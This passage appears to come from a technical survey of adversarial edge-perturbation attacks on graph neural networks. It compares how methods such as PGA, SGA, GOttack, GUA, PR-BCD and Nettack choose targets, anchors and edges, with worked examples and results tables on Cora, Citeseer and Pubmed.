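Step 1 is based on the idea that a target is already close to its second most likely class, so neighbours from that class should change its label soonest. But the pooling in step 2 removes most of this restriction. Pubmed has only three classes, and very probably each is the second most likely class for at least one of the 692 targets. If so, the pool contains the whole graph and all 13.4 million pairs remain. The same probably happens in Cora, which has seven classes and 276 targets.

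The gradient ranking in step 4 therefore accounts for nearly all of the reduction in candidate pairs. Since $k$ pairs contain at most $k$ different anchors, at most $692k$ pairs are left in Pubmed. If $k$ were 1,000, the limit would be 692,000 pairs, or 0.36% of the original number. The paper gives no value for $k$.

Pooling also means that the targets with the largest gradients determine the anchors for all the others. Suppose target P is in class 1 and leans towards class 2, while target Q is in class 2 and leans towards class 3. P's best anchors are three nodes in class 2, with gradients of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.47. Q's best anchors are two nodes in class 3, with gradients of 0.30 and 0.28. If $k$ is 3, the attack keeps only P's anchors, so it can connect Q only to nodes of Q's own class. Those edges would strengthen Q's label. The attack recomputes the gradients before each step, so it won't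 add them, but it has no useful edge left to add to Q.

A shared anchor also has less influence on each target as the attack reuses it, because its degree rises. An anchor that starts with one edge has two after PGA connects it to one target, and eleven after PGA connects it to ten. The GCN formula gives it half as much weight in a target's average at eleven edges as at two, since $\sqrt{3/12} = 1/2$. The drop also affects targets that have already flipped, so some of them could flip back.

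The pool's one advantage is that a target can also connect to anchors outside its second most likely class, which helps if another class is easier to reach.

For removals, PGA considers only nodes within a set number of steps from a target. Zhu and colleagues require one end of a removed edge to be a target, and only direct neighbours share an edge with a target, so searching two steps away adds no removable edges. Pubmed nodes have 4.5 edges on average, so the 692 low-degree targets probably have fewer than 3,100 removable edges in total.

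Zhu and colleagues write that this narrowing makes PGA faster without making it less effective. Their experiments don't test whether PGA remains as effective, because they compare ways of choosing targets but not ways of choosing anchors.

### SGA and the second most likely class

PGA's anchor rule comes from SGA, a targeted attack that Li, Xie and colleagues (2020) designed in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* to avoid processing the whole graph for a single target. SGA's surrogate is a two-layer SGC, which is a GCN without the ReLU. Only nodes within two steps of a target affect its scores in this model, so SGA extracts the subgraph of those nodes and computes its gradients there.

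The subgraph contains the edges that SGA might remove, but most of the nodes it might connect to the target lie outside the subgraph. Adding all of them would make the attack slow again, so SGA adds only nodes in the target's second most likely class. If the classes are equally large, that is about 355 nodes in the connected part of Cora and 6,570 in Pubmed. Of these, SGA keeps only the nodes with the largest gradients, one for each edge flip in the budget. For a Pubmed target with four edges and a budget of four, this leaves four of the 19,712 nodes that aren't already connected to the target.

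After each addition, SGA brings the anchor's neighbours into the subgraph if they are now within two steps of the target. In direct attacks on Pubmed, Li and colleagues found SGA up to 1,976 times as fast as Nettack, a targeted attack that Zügner and colleagues published in 2018.

When a prediction is confident, its probabilities round to 0 and 1 and the gradients vanish. SGA avoids this by dividing the class scores by a constant before the softmax. With exact arithmetic, this would not change the ranking of the anchors. SGA's loss is the difference between two log-probabilities, which equals the difference between the two raw scores, so the division shrinks all the gradients by the same factor.

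SGA picks anchors for each target separately, so one target can't crowd out another's anchors as P did with Q. But it can't recover if the second most likely class is the wrong choice.

### Is the second most likely class the easiest to reach?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the most probable wrong class often isn't the easiest one to move the target into. A class's probability shows how far the target has to move, but not how quickly changing edges can move it there. MiBTack therefore tries one edge flip towards every wrong class before it chooses a direction.

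Zang, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks*, use a quicker estimate that takes both into account. For a target with predicted class $y$, they choose the class $c$ with the smallest value of

$$\frac{|p_c-p_y|}{\|\nabla p_c-\nabla p_y\|_2}$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$ and the gradients are with respect to the target's possible edges. For the Cora node whose class probabilities appeared earlier, the gaps to the second and third most likely classes are 0.802 and 0.821, which differ by only 2.4%. If the gradient towards the third class is more than 2.4% larger, the third class is closer by this estimate.

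In *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded which classes the anchors came from in an attack without a class rule. The last column shows the share expected if the attack had picked evenly from all the wrong classes.

| Network | Wrong classes | Anchors from the second most likely class | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
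| Cora | 6 | 31% | 17% |
| Citeseer | 5 | 34% | 20% |
| Pubmed | 2 | 89% | 50% |

The attack chose anchors from the second most likely class almost twice as often as an even split would, so the class is a useful hint. But a rule allowing only anchors from that class would have excluded about two thirds of those the attack chose in Cora and Citeseer.

The same paper compares SGA with Nettack, which has no class rule but used the same kind of surrogate. With an SGC as the victim and a budget equal to the target's degree, Nettack changed the predicted class of 93% of targets in Cora, 86% in Citeseer and 99% in Pubmed. SGA did so for 82%, 67% and 95%. The difference is smallest in Pubmed, where the rule excludes only one wrong class. The rule may not account for the whole difference, because SGA also limits the number of anchors and ranks them by gradient, while Nettack computes the effect of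 each edge flip.

However, Alom, Ngo and colleagues (2025) found in *GOttack* that, with a budget of one edge, SGA flipped more Cora targets than Nettack on all three victim models (41% against 34% for a GCN). One possible reason is that a single edge can flip only targets close to a decision boundary, and for those the second most likely class is more often the right one to connect to. An attacker with a larger budget would do better to keep a few anchors from each wrong class than many from one.

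### Measuring the noise of a link

Fang and colleagues instead score each possible anchor directly. They define the noise of an added edge between target $u$ and anchor $v$ as

$$\frac{-\sum_c p_{u,c}\log p_{v,c}}{\sqrt{d_v+2}}$$

The numerator is large if the anchor's prediction gives little probability to the target's class. The denominator comes from the GCN's weighting and counts the anchor's existing edges, the new edge, and the anchor itself. The target's degree doesn't appear because it is the same for every anchor.

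Here are three possible anchors for a target whose class the model predicts with certainty:

| Anchor | Degree | Probability of the target's class | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.001 | 4.0 |
| Y | 18 | 0.001 | 1.5 |
| Z | 1 | 0.05 | 1.7 |

X is by far the best node to connect to. Y is as clearly outside the target's class as X is, but its many edges reduce its influence so much that it ranks below Z.

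The simplest attack in the paper adds the edges with the most noise. A stronger version uses noise only to make a shortlist of five anchors for each flip in the budget. It then repeatedly adds the edge that most reduces the probability of the target's class. The table shows the percentage of targets flipped on a GCN and the time per target.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Seconds (Pubmed) |
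|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 90.4 | 83.4 | 96.8 | 30.9 |
| SGA | 85.4 | 66.9 | 96.0 | 0.3 |
| Most noise | 74.7 | 62.2 | 90.7 | 0.01 |
| Noise shortlist | 93.6 | 93.4 | 98.0 | 1.4 |

Noise alone is a mediocre criterion for choosing anchors, probably because the formula doesn't account for which wrong class an anchor belongs to. Four noisy anchors from four different classes each push the target's prediction toward a different class, and any one class might not gain enough to become the prediction.

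Noise works well as a shortlist. For a target with four edges, the attack compares only 20 anchors, yet it flipped more targets than Nettack, which considers nearly every node. The comparison favours the shortlist somewhat, because its surrogate was a GCN like the victim, while Nettack's was an SGC. With an SGC as the victim, Nettack was ahead on Cora and Pubmed by 5 and 3 points, and slightly behind on Citeseer. The shortlist therefore reduces the attack's effectiveness only a little, and it makes the attack about 20 times as fast on Pubmed.

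The chosen anchors had few edges, with average degrees of 1.7 in Cora and 1.2 in Pubmed, where the average node has more than four. This isn't independent evidence that low-degree anchors are better, because the noise formula already favours them.

### Anchors at the edge of the graph

GOttack, an attack by Alom and colleagues, shortlists nodes using only the graph's structure. It counts how often each node occupies each of the 73 distinct positions, called orbits, in small connected patterns of up to five nodes. A node is shortlisted if its two most frequent orbits are 15 and 18, which are end points three or four edges away from another end of the same pattern. About 23% of nodes qualify, and GOttack chooses the one whose edge to the target most increases the surrogate's loss. The counting takes 0.17 seconds on Cora and only needs to be done once for all targets.

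Alom and colleagues reason that such nodes lie at the periphery, far from most targets. In a graph where neighbours tend to share a class, distant nodes are more likely to belong to other classes. But low degree could explain the effect equally well. A node with one edge can only be an end point, so the rule favours low-degree nodes, which a GCN weights heavily. Comparing the results with those from an equally large shortlist of the lowest-degree nodes would help separate the two explanations.

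They also checked how often Nettack, which doesn't use orbits, chose these nodes as its first anchor:

| Network | Share of all nodes | Share of Nettack's first anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Polblogs | 9.4% | 97.5% |
| Cora | 24.0% | 77.0% |
| Citeseer | 22.0% | 51.6% |
| Pubmed | 20.1% | 25.0% |
| BlogCatalog | 3.3% | 2.5% |

Alom and colleagues conclude that gradient-based attacks mostly choose such nodes. This is true of Nettack in the first three networks, but in Pubmed and BlogCatalog it chose them about as often as expected by chance.

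GOttack's advantage over other attacks is also small. The paper reports an overall misclassification rate of 52.08% with one flip, compared with 47.02% for Nettack. These are medians over 15 combinations of network and victim model. By the mean, SGA is slightly ahead of GOttack, at 46.3% to 45.9%, and Nettack is at 44.8%. SGA was also faster than GOttack on four of the five networks.

### Anchors from explanation methods

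Chanda, Gheshlaghi and Soltani (2023), in *Explainability-Based Adversarial Attack on Graphs Through Edge Perturbation*, choose both ends of each changed edge with GNNExplainer, a tool that finds the existing edges on which a prediction most depends. They collect the two most important edges for every node in the graph and treat the nodes at the ends of these edges as important. Their attack adds random edges between important nodes of different classes and removes random edges between important nodes of the same class.

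On Cora, the GCN's misclassification rate rose from 18.8% to 35.5% when most of the changes were additions. Choosing among important nodes worked better than choosing among all nodes at every tested ratio of additions to removals. This is somewhat surprising, since two edges for each of 2,708 nodes could easily include most of the graph.

The number of edge flips behind these results is unclear because Chanda and colleagues measure the size of the attack by the difference in the number of edges before and after, so an addition and a removal cancel out. An attack with a difference below 5% can therefore make far more flips than a 5% budget would allow. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with a 5% budget, the DICE attack, which also adds random edges between classes and removes them within classes, lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora by only 0.6 points.

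### One set of anchors for every target

The word "anchor" has two meanings in this literature. In PGA, an anchor is any node whose edge to a target is changed, so different targets can have different anchors. Zang and colleagues use the word for a small fixed set of nodes that works against any target. To attack a node, the attacker flips its connection to every member of the set, adding the edge if it is missing and removing it if it exists.

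Their method, GUA, learns the set from the training nodes. It gives every node in the graph a strength between 0 and 1, starting from 0, and goes through the training nodes one by one. If the current strengths don't flip a training node's label, GUA adjusts them by a small amount that does. It also limits the total size of the strengths, which keeps the set small. After each pass, the nodes with a strength above 0.5 form the set. GUA stops once the set flips the labels of more than 90% of the training nodes, or after 100 passes.

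In Cora, sets of about eight anchors flipped 84% of test nodes on average. One set of only six flipped 80%. Zang and colleagues compared GUA with simpler ways of choosing about the same number of anchors. The figures are the percentage of targets flipped:

| Anchors | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| Random nodes | 22.0 | 26.6 |
| Random nodes from the top 10% by degree | 26.7 | 51.7 |
| Random nodes of one class | 62.6 | 54.5 |
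| Most confident nodes of one class | 79.6 | 73.5 |
| GUA's set | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| Separate anchors for each target | 89.7 | 84.8 |

In Cora, most of the gain comes from taking all the anchors from one class, so that they pull the target in the same direction. Choosing nodes that the model classifies confidently adds another 17 points, and GUA's optimisation adds fewer than 5. In Citeseer, high-degree anchors flipped almost twice as many targets as random nodes did, which is harder to explain because a GCN gives such anchors less weight.

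GUA's sets also consist almost entirely of nodes from one class, which limits which nodes they can flip. In Cora, they flipped 96.5% of the nodes outside that class and none of the nodes in it.

The last row comes from the Fast Gradient Attack, which chooses anchors for each target by gradient. The share of targets it flipped in Cora was only 5.5 percentage points higher than GUA's, but it used 1,406 different anchors. A fixed set therefore suits an attacker who controls a few accounts and wants to attack a few targets. In a global attack it wastes edges, changing about eight per target when one is enough for most Cora nodes. PGA's budget of 263 edge flips would cover only 33 targets. After those 33 attacks, each anchor would have about 33 new edges, and its weight in each target's average would have fallen sharply. Zang and colleagues' experiments avoid this problem because every attack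 starts from the clean graph.

### Choosing nodes to alter

An attacker with a few accounts can also change the accounts' own features instead of edges, so that the model misclassifies other nodes. An altered node should mislead as many others as possible, whereas an anchor in a targeted attack has to mislead only one. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) studies this problem for an attacker who can see the graph but not the model's parameters or predictions. The attacker can alter 1% of the nodes, but not the best-connected ones, which in a social network would be celebrity accounts.

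The method scores each node with a random walk. At every step, the walker moves to a random neighbour or stays where it is, all with equal probability. If $M$ is the matrix of these probabilities, the score of node $i$ is

$$I_i=\sum_j [M^L]_{ji}$$

The entry $[M^L]_{ji}$ is the probability that a walk of $L$ steps from node $j$ ends at node $i$. Under a simplifying assumption about the ReLUs, the expected influence of $i$'s features on $j$'s scores in an $L$-layer GCN that takes plain averages is proportional to this probability. The sum of these probabilities over all $j$ therefore estimates how strongly $i$ affects the whole graph. This sum is similar to PageRank, except that PageRank follows the walk until its probabilities stop changing and includes random restarts.

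Well-connected nodes tend to score highly. If a hub has four neighbours with no other edges and $L$ is 1, the hub scores $1/5 + 4\times 1/2 = 2.2$ and each neighbour scores $1/2 + 1/5 = 0.7$. With the GCN's degree-based weights, the sums are closer, at 1.46 and 0.82, but the order is the same. The linear form $\hat{A}^2XW$, which Mafi and colleagues use to study feature changes, also favours hubs. Changing the features of $i$ moves the scores of $j$ in proportion to $[\hat{A}^2]_{ji}$, which is positive for many $j$ when $i$ is a hub. The preference for low-degree anchors therefore reverses, because a node with many edges has a weak effect on any one new neighbour but reaches many existing ones.

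When Ma and colleagues altered the features of the highest-scoring nodes, the classification loss kept rising as the changes grew larger, but the accuracy soon stopped falling. High-scoring nodes often influence the same neighbours, and causing the same node to be misclassified again doesn't lower accuracy further. Suppose altering node X can cause ten nodes to be misclassified, altering Y can affect nine of the same ten, and altering Z can affect five others. Altering the two highest scorers, X and Y, causes ten nodes to be misclassified, while altering X and Z causes fifteen.

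Their greedy correction accounts for this overlap. For each node in the graph, it lists the 30 nodes that most influence that node. It picks the node that appears on the most lists, deletes those lists, removes the picked node's neighbours from the candidates, and repeats. The table shows the accuracy of a two-layer GCN, in per cent, when the attack cannot pick the 10% of nodes with the highest degrees.

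| Altered nodes | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 75.1 | 85.7 |
| Random | 81.3 | 71.3 | 82.0 |
| Highest degree | 78.2 | 67.5 | 78.9 |
| Random-walk score | 79.5 | 69.9 | 79.8 |
| Corrected score | 78.5 | 65.1 | 77.3 |

Choosing the allowed nodes with the most edges worked better than the uncorrected score in all three networks, and about as well as the corrected score in Cora. The correction helped much more against JKNet, a seven-layer model, where it lowered accuracy on Cora to 52.7%, while choosing the nodes with the most edges lowered it to 60.7%. Each altered node influences more of the graph in a deeper model, so overlap is probably a bigger problem there. The corrected attack was weaker when fewer well-connected nodes were available, leaving the GCN with 78.5% accuracy on Cora when the best-connected 10% of nodes were off limits and 80.7% when the best-connected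 30% were.

Ma and colleagues made the same feature change to every altered node. They based it on the model's average gradients, which stood in for an attacker's knowledge of the subject. *GAIM* (2024) criticises earlier attacks for choosing the nodes and the feature changes separately, since the best nodes to alter may depend on how the attacker can alter them.

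## How does a greedy attack choose edges, and what does it cost?

After choosing its targets and anchors, PGA still has far more candidate edges than it can flip. In Pubmed, a $k$ of 1,000 leaves at most 692,000 candidate pairs, or about 312 for each of the 2,216 flips in the budget. There are too many possible sets of 2,216 edges to compare, so PGA chooses greedily. It flips the edge that looks best, then re-evaluates the candidates before the next flip, and never reconsiders an earlier choice.

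### The loop

A greedy attack needs a trained surrogate, a list of candidate edges, and an attack loss that rises as the predictions get worse. It then repeats these steps:

1. Run the surrogate on the current graph and compute the attack loss.
2. Compute the edge gradient of every candidate, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to that edge's entry in the adjacency matrix.
3. Discard the candidates whose gradient has the wrong sign for a flip.
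4. Flip the remaining candidate with the largest gradient, ignoring its sign.
5. Stop if the budget is spent. Otherwise, return to step 1 with the new graph.

One backward pass through the surrogate gives the gradients for all candidate edge flips, whereas testing the flips individually would take one run of the model per flip.

The third step is necessary because each entry can change in only one direction. An absent edge's entry can only rise from 0, and an existing edge's entry can only fall from 1. Suppose an existing edge has a gradient of +0.8, an absent one has +0.5 and another existing one has −0.6. The first has the largest gradient, but removing it would lower the loss, so the attack should remove the third. GraD, the poisoning attack from *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, enforces this by setting a pair's score to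 zero if its gradient has the wrong sign for the change it can make. The description of PGA mentions only the largest gradient, but PGA also removes edges, so it needs some version of the same rule.

GraD also retrains its surrogate before every flip, since the victim will train on the altered graph. PGA trains its surrogate only once, which takes less computation. To test PGA as a poisoning attack, Zhu and colleagues trained new victim models on the graphs that the evasion attack produced. The GCN's accuracy was 65.90% on Cora and 30.20% on Pubmed, almost the same as in the evasion attack (66.26% and 29.98%). Retraining the victim didn't undo the damage, so training the surrogate once seems good enough for PGA.

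### Why a gradient only estimates the effect of a flip

A gradient gives the effect of a tiny change in an edge, but a flip changes the edge by a full unit. In the averaging model used for nodes A to D, the gradient-based estimate of the drop in a node's score from one fake neighbour is $(1+m)/(d+1)$, the initial rate given earlier. The actual drop is $(1+m)/(d+2)$. The gradient therefore overstates the effect by a third for node A, which has two neighbours, and by about 5% for node C, which has twenty.

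For removals, the error goes the other way. Removing a neighbour with score $x$ lowers the node's score by $(x-m)/d$, but the gradient predicts $(x-m)/(d+1)$. Suppose one of A's two neighbours has a score of 1:

| Flip at node A | Predicted drop | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|
| Add a neighbour with score −1 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Remove the neighbour with score 1 | 0.23 | 0.35 |

Either flip changes A's label. The removal is slightly more effective, but the gradient ranks the addition much higher. This bias is largest at low degrees, where PGA searches for targets. A GCN weights neighbours differently, so the size of the error will differ.

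A curved loss adds another error. With the steep loss tanh(5 × score) from the earlier example, the gradient predicts that one fake edge to node B will lower the loss by 0.0016. The actual drop is 0.028, about 18 times as much, because the edge moves B off the flat part of the curve. Nettack avoids both errors by calculating the effect of each whole flip on its linear surrogate. This calculation is practical for a single target, but a global attack would have to repeat it for every candidate pair in each round.

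### The greedy step

Zhu and colleagues noticed that many candidates share the same maximum gradient in each round. PGA therefore flips several edges after each gradient computation. The number of edges is called the greedy step, $K$, and with a budget of $\Delta$ flips the attack needs

$$\left\lceil \frac{\Delta}{K} \right\rceil$$

gradient computations.

A baseline that searched all pairs greedily took four hours on Pubmed. If it flipped one edge at a time, each round took about 6.5 seconds. At that speed, different greedy steps would give these times:

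| Greedy step | Gradient computations | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,216 | 4 hours |
| 10 | 222 | 24 minutes |
| 100 | 23 | 2.5 minutes |

PGA has fewer candidates, so its rounds should be faster. Zhu and colleagues plot its running times and report that they are lower than those of existing attacks in most cases, particularly on larger networks. They also write that the larger step keeps the attack effective, but they don't say which step they used or compare the results of different steps.

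### What a larger step loses

Within a step, the attack doesn't account for the effects of its own edge flips. Suppose the attacker can add five edges to nodes A to D, with plenty of anchors that have a score of −1, and uses a loss that adds up the nodes' scores but excludes any node whose label has already changed. If the attack recomputes the gradients after every edge flip, it adds the first edge to B, the second to A, the next two to B and the last to C. This changes the labels of A and B. With a step of five, it computes the gradients only once. B has the largest gradient, and all its possible anchors tie, so B gets all five edges, although three would have been enough to change its label, and A keeps its label.

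Ignoring flipped nodes doesn't help here, because the attack recomputes the loss only after the step is over. A step of two, three or four would still flip both nodes, because the attack would recompute the gradient in time to redirect an edge to A.

Whether the ties that Zhu and colleagues observed weaken the attack therefore depends on which nodes the tied edges connect. Flipping the edges together barely weakens the attack if they lead to a hundred different targets, but most of the flips are redundant if the edges connect one target to a hundred interchangeable anchors.

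Edges added in the same step can also weaken each other if they share an anchor, and the gradients don't account for this. If the attack connects an anchor with one existing edge to twenty targets in one step, each new edge has only $\sqrt{3/22}$, or 37%, of the weight it would have had alone. An attack that flips one edge at a time would switch to another anchor as the gradients fell.

A simple safeguard would be to allow each target and each anchor only one new edge per step. In the example, A and B would then share the first step, however large that step is. The safeguard would take almost no extra computation, but PGA's published algorithm doesn't include it.

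In PGA's experiments, a small step matters most on the networks where it takes little computation. On Cora, the budget of 263 flips is smaller than the number of targets, so every duplicate edge leaves the attacker with one fewer possible flip. But a step of 1 takes only 263 gradient computations on a small graph. On Pubmed, a step of 1 takes more computations and each is slower, but the attacker has more than three flips per target and can tolerate some duplicates.

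### Relaxed search

PGD adjusts the weights of all candidate pairs together, rather than committing to edges one at a time, and treats each weight as the probability of flipping that pair. After the last iteration, it draws several random sets of flips from these probabilities, rejects those that exceed the budget and keeps the best. Geisler and colleagues' version also tries the $\Delta$ pairs with the largest weights.

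PGD can reduce the weight of an edge that turns out to be a poor choice, while a greedy attack can't undo its choices. PGD's number of iterations also doesn't depend on the budget. On Pubmed, PGD took more than 30 minutes, in which time the greedy baseline would have completed about 280 of the 2,216 rounds it needed.

The disadvantage of PGD is that it optimises a graph with fractional edges, which the final graph can't have. By the earlier rule, a fake edge with a weight above 0.4 flips a node that has three neighbours and a margin of 0.1. If there are two such nodes and the budget is one edge, PGD can give half an edge to each and appear to flip both. The real attack has to add a whole edge, so it can flip only one of them. Geisler and colleagues call this kind of gap the relaxation error and recommend monitoring it.

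### Searching in random blocks

Full greedy search and PGD both need a lot of memory because most of their candidates are edges that don't exist. Pubmed's existing edges take up only 1.77 MB. But to compute the gradient for an absent edge, the attack has to represent that edge explicitly, and a matrix with an entry for every pair of nodes takes 1.56 GB. For Arxiv, the matrix alone takes 115 GB, and Geisler and colleagues estimate that PGD would need around 1 TB.

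An alternative, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), applies projected gradient descent to a random block of node pairs. After each update, it keeps the pairs with positive weights and replaces the rest with new random ones. If more than half of the weights are still positive, it also drops the pairs with the smallest weights so that half the block is new. This keeps promising pairs in the block while the attack tries others. In the main experiments, PR-BCD ran for 500 rounds and used the last 100 to fine-tune the weights without replacing any pairs.

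The greedy variant, GR-BCD, draws a new block of candidate edges in every round and flips those with the largest gradients. Zhu and colleagues call this attack GreedyRBCD in their experiments. GR-BCD fixes the number of rounds, so its greedy step, the number of edges it flips per round, grows with the budget. With 500 rounds and a 10% budget, it flips about 9 edges per round on Pubmed and about 230 on Arxiv.

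These blocks cover very different shares of the possible pairs in each graph. On Pubmed, a block has 2.5 million pairs, or 1.3% of the total, and almost every pair appears at least once across 500 fresh blocks. On Arxiv, with blocks of 10 million pairs, only about 29% of the possible pairs appear. On Products, a network of 2.4 million Amazon products, less than 0.2% do.

Geisler and colleagues compared the attacks with a budget of 10% of the edges. The greedy attacks used masked cross-entropy and the others used the tanh margin. The table gives the GCN's accuracy in per cent. A dash means that the paper has no result for an attack that stores every pair.

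| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Pubmed | Arxiv | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.7 | 71.6 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 75.1 |
| Full greedy | 64.1 | 57.4 | – | – | – |
| PGD | 66.2 | 59.4 | – | – | – |
| GR-BCD | 62.2 | 55.0 | 59.2 | 29.2 | 53.8 |
| PR-BCD | 64.5 | 56.8 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 46.5 |

On the two small networks, both block-wise attacks were slightly stronger than the versions that considered every pair. The ties that Zhu and colleagues observed may explain why missing pairs matter so little. If many edges are equally good, a random block will usually contain some of them.

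GR-BCD was stronger than PR-BCD on the three smaller networks but weaker on Arxiv and Products, by 5.7 and 7.3 points. Large greedy steps may explain the weaker results, since GR-BCD flips fewer than ten edges per round on the smaller networks and more than ten thousand on Products. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the networks also differ in size, degree and the share of pairs that the search covers. Running GR-BCD on Arxiv with ten times as many rounds would test it more directly.

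Which attack is stronger also depends on the budget. In a separate test on Cora-ML, GR-BCD reduced the GCN's accuracy to 61.9% with a 10% budget, compared with 63.5% for PR-BCD. When the budget was half the number of edges, PR-BCD reduced accuracy to 30.9% and GR-BCD to 33.3%. GR-BCD was also weaker against a GCN that first spreads each node's connections over a wider neighbourhood, leaving 70.3% accuracy at a 10% budget, compared with 64.5% for PR-BCD. Geisler and colleagues conclude that the gradient is an excellent guide to useful flips for an ordinary GCN but not for every model. They also note that GR-BCD rarely reverses a flip, so an early mistake usually stays in the graph.

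Block-wise search saves much memory and time. On Pubmed, PR-BCD used at most 0.89 GB and took 0.32 seconds per round, or under three minutes for 500 rounds. On Arxiv, it used 4.29 GB and took 1.55 seconds per round, or about 13 minutes for 500 rounds. Elsewhere in the same paper, Geisler and colleagues report that training the GCN and attacking Arxiv took less than two minutes in total. That is inconsistent with the 13-minute figure, but even 13 minutes is far less than the four hours that full greedy search took on the much smaller Pubmed.

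### PGA's results

Zhu and colleagues compared PGA with these methods at a 5% budget, with the following accuracies for the GCN:

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.02 | 71.46 | 82.94 | 79.18 |
| Full greedy | 75.30 | 65.80 | 74.30 | 58.22 |
| PGD with tanh margin | 72.26 | 65.58 | 71.68 | 68.92 |
| PR-BCD | 70.26 | 63.64 | 69.18 | 41.10 |
| GR-BCD | 68.90 | 62.86 | 67.22 | 29.58 |
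| PGA | 66.26 | 61.12 | 62.62 | 29.98 |

PGA was the strongest attack on three networks, beating GR-BCD by 1.7 to 4.6 points. On Pubmed the two were effectively tied, with GR-BCD ahead by 0.4 points, about one standard deviation. GR-BCD has no filters for degree or margin, so its result on Pubmed shows that an attack can do very well there without selecting vulnerable targets in advance.

PGA's fixed target list may have limited its results on Pubmed. With more than three flips per target, PGA could run out of labels to change before it used its whole budget, while GR-BCD could move on to other nodes. Zhu and colleagues also found that PGA's gains on Pubmed slowed as the budget grew, which fits this explanation.

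The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of target selection on the other networks either, because PGA and GR-BCD also differ in their candidate edges, and PGA adds the tanh margin to masked cross-entropy in its loss. The full greedy baseline is even weaker evidence about the value of greedy search, because it is a variant of Meta-Self without retraining and its poor results may come from its loss. In Geisler and colleagues' experiments, where both greedy methods used the same loss, full greedy search was less than 3 points behind GR-BCD.

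The PGD result on Pubmed also looks wrong. PR-BCD is essentially PGD on a random block, yet it lowered accuracy there by 28 points more than PGD did. On the other three networks, the difference was between 1.9 and 2.5 points. PGD probably had unsuitable settings for Pubmed. It did better there with the Carlini-Wagner loss, which lowered accuracy to 54.64%.

Zhu and colleagues' accuracies on Pubmed are much lower than those Geisler and colleagues found for the same attacks and nominal budget, where GR-BCD left the GCN with 66.1% accuracy and PR-BCD left it with 68.6%. This is probably because Zhu and colleagues attacked fewer nodes. Their averages are all multiples of 0.02 percentage points, which suggests five runs on 1,000 test nodes. If so, their budget of 2,216 flips, 5% of edges, allows 2.2 flips per test node. Geisler and colleagues tested on nearly all of Pubmed's 19,717 nodes, so the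 same budget allows only about one flip for every nine test nodes.

### How many edges does greedy search waste?

A fixed budget hides how many of the flips were unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues measured this for targeted attacks by letting each attack continue until it had flipped all of 250 target nodes, then counting the edges. They compared MiBTack with two greedy attacks, the Fast Gradient Attack (FGA), which follows edge gradients, and Nettack. These are the totals for a GCN:

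| Network | FGA | Nettack | MiBTack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 384 | 357 | 330 |
| Citeseer | 484 | 438 | 444 |
| Polblogs | 2,038 | 2,011 | 1,961 |
| Pubmed | 357 | 354 | 348 |

On Cora, FGA used 16% more edges than MiBTack, and Nettack used 8% more. The differences were much smaller on Polblogs and Pubmed, and on Citeseer Nettack needed six fewer edges than MiBTack. Nettack also appears to have needed fewer edges on Pubmed with two other victim models. The totals were 359 against 364 for SGC, and 514 against 527 for APPNP, a GNN that spreads its predictions along the edges using personalised PageRank. MiBTack's totals are also upper bounds on the true minimum, so greedy search could be further from that minimum than it is from MiBTack.

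Zhang and colleagues argue that greedy search accumulates more errors when a target needs many flips. They cite Polblogs, where MiBTack saved the most edges in number. But it used only 4% fewer edges than FGA there, where targets took about eight edges on average, and 14% fewer on Cora, where they took 1.3. If errors built up with every flip, the relative saving should have been larger on Polblogs.

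Much of MiBTack's advantage over FGA on Cora seems to come from choosing which wrong class to aim for. MiBTack used 54 fewer edges there, of which its initial test of the wrong classes accounts for 34 and its relaxed search for 20. Polblogs has only two classes, so there is only one wrong class to aim for, and removing the test changed the total by just six edges.

FGA and Nettack are both greedy, but Nettack needed fewer edges in all four networks, even though it uses a simpler surrogate model and FGA uses the victim model's own gradients. This suggests that some of FGA's unnecessary edges come from relying on gradients. Nettack probably needs fewer because it calculates the effect of flipping an edge completely.

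Geisler and colleagues found a similar pattern with a version of PR-BCD for single targets. With a budget of half the target's degree, PR-BCD flipped the predictions for 64% of targets on Cora-ML, compared with 53% for Nettack. On Citeseer, Nettack was slightly ahead, 67% to 66%. Relaxed search therefore has an advantage on some networks, but it isn't always better than a greedy attack that evaluates its edge flips accurately.

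### When is the greedy choice exact?

If greedy search tests each edge by flipping it and running the victim model, it finds the smallest attack on any node of robustness 1, because its first round tries every possible single flip. About 80% of the nodes in Cora have robustness 1, according to the exhaustive search described earlier. An attack that ranks edges by gradient can still miss the right edge on these nodes.

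In the averaging model with two classes, greedy search is exact for any single target. The label depends only on the sum of the scores, so the best set of $k$ anchors is the $k$ anchors with the lowest scores. With three classes, greedy search can use more edges than necessary. Suppose a target's sums are 10 for its own class, 7 for class two and 5 for class three, and each available anchor adds either 1.4 to class two or 2.7 to class three. Greedy search compares the margins after one edge, 1.6 for class two and 2.3 for class three, and chooses class two. It keeps choosing class two and needs three edges in total. Two edges towards class three would have been enough, because $5+2\times2.7=10.4$. MiBTack's class test would choose class three, since a single edge closes a larger share of that gap.

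A global attacker can also choose targets greedily without loss, starting with the one that needs the fewest edges, if the targets don't affect each other and the attacker knows how many edges each one needs. The proof by Geisler and colleagues mentioned earlier assumes that this number depends only on the target's margin, but its exchange argument works for any known numbers. If a plan includes one target and leaves out another that needs fewer edges, swapping them flips the same number of labels with fewer edges.

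The argument holds only if all targets are equally valuable. If the attacker wants to lower accuracy and doesn't know the true labels, the expected gain from flipping a node is its margin, as calculated earlier. Suppose the attacker can use three edges in total on nodes A to D. Choosing the targets that need the fewest edges flips A and D, for an expected gain of 0.34, while using all three edges on B gives an expected gain of 0.9.

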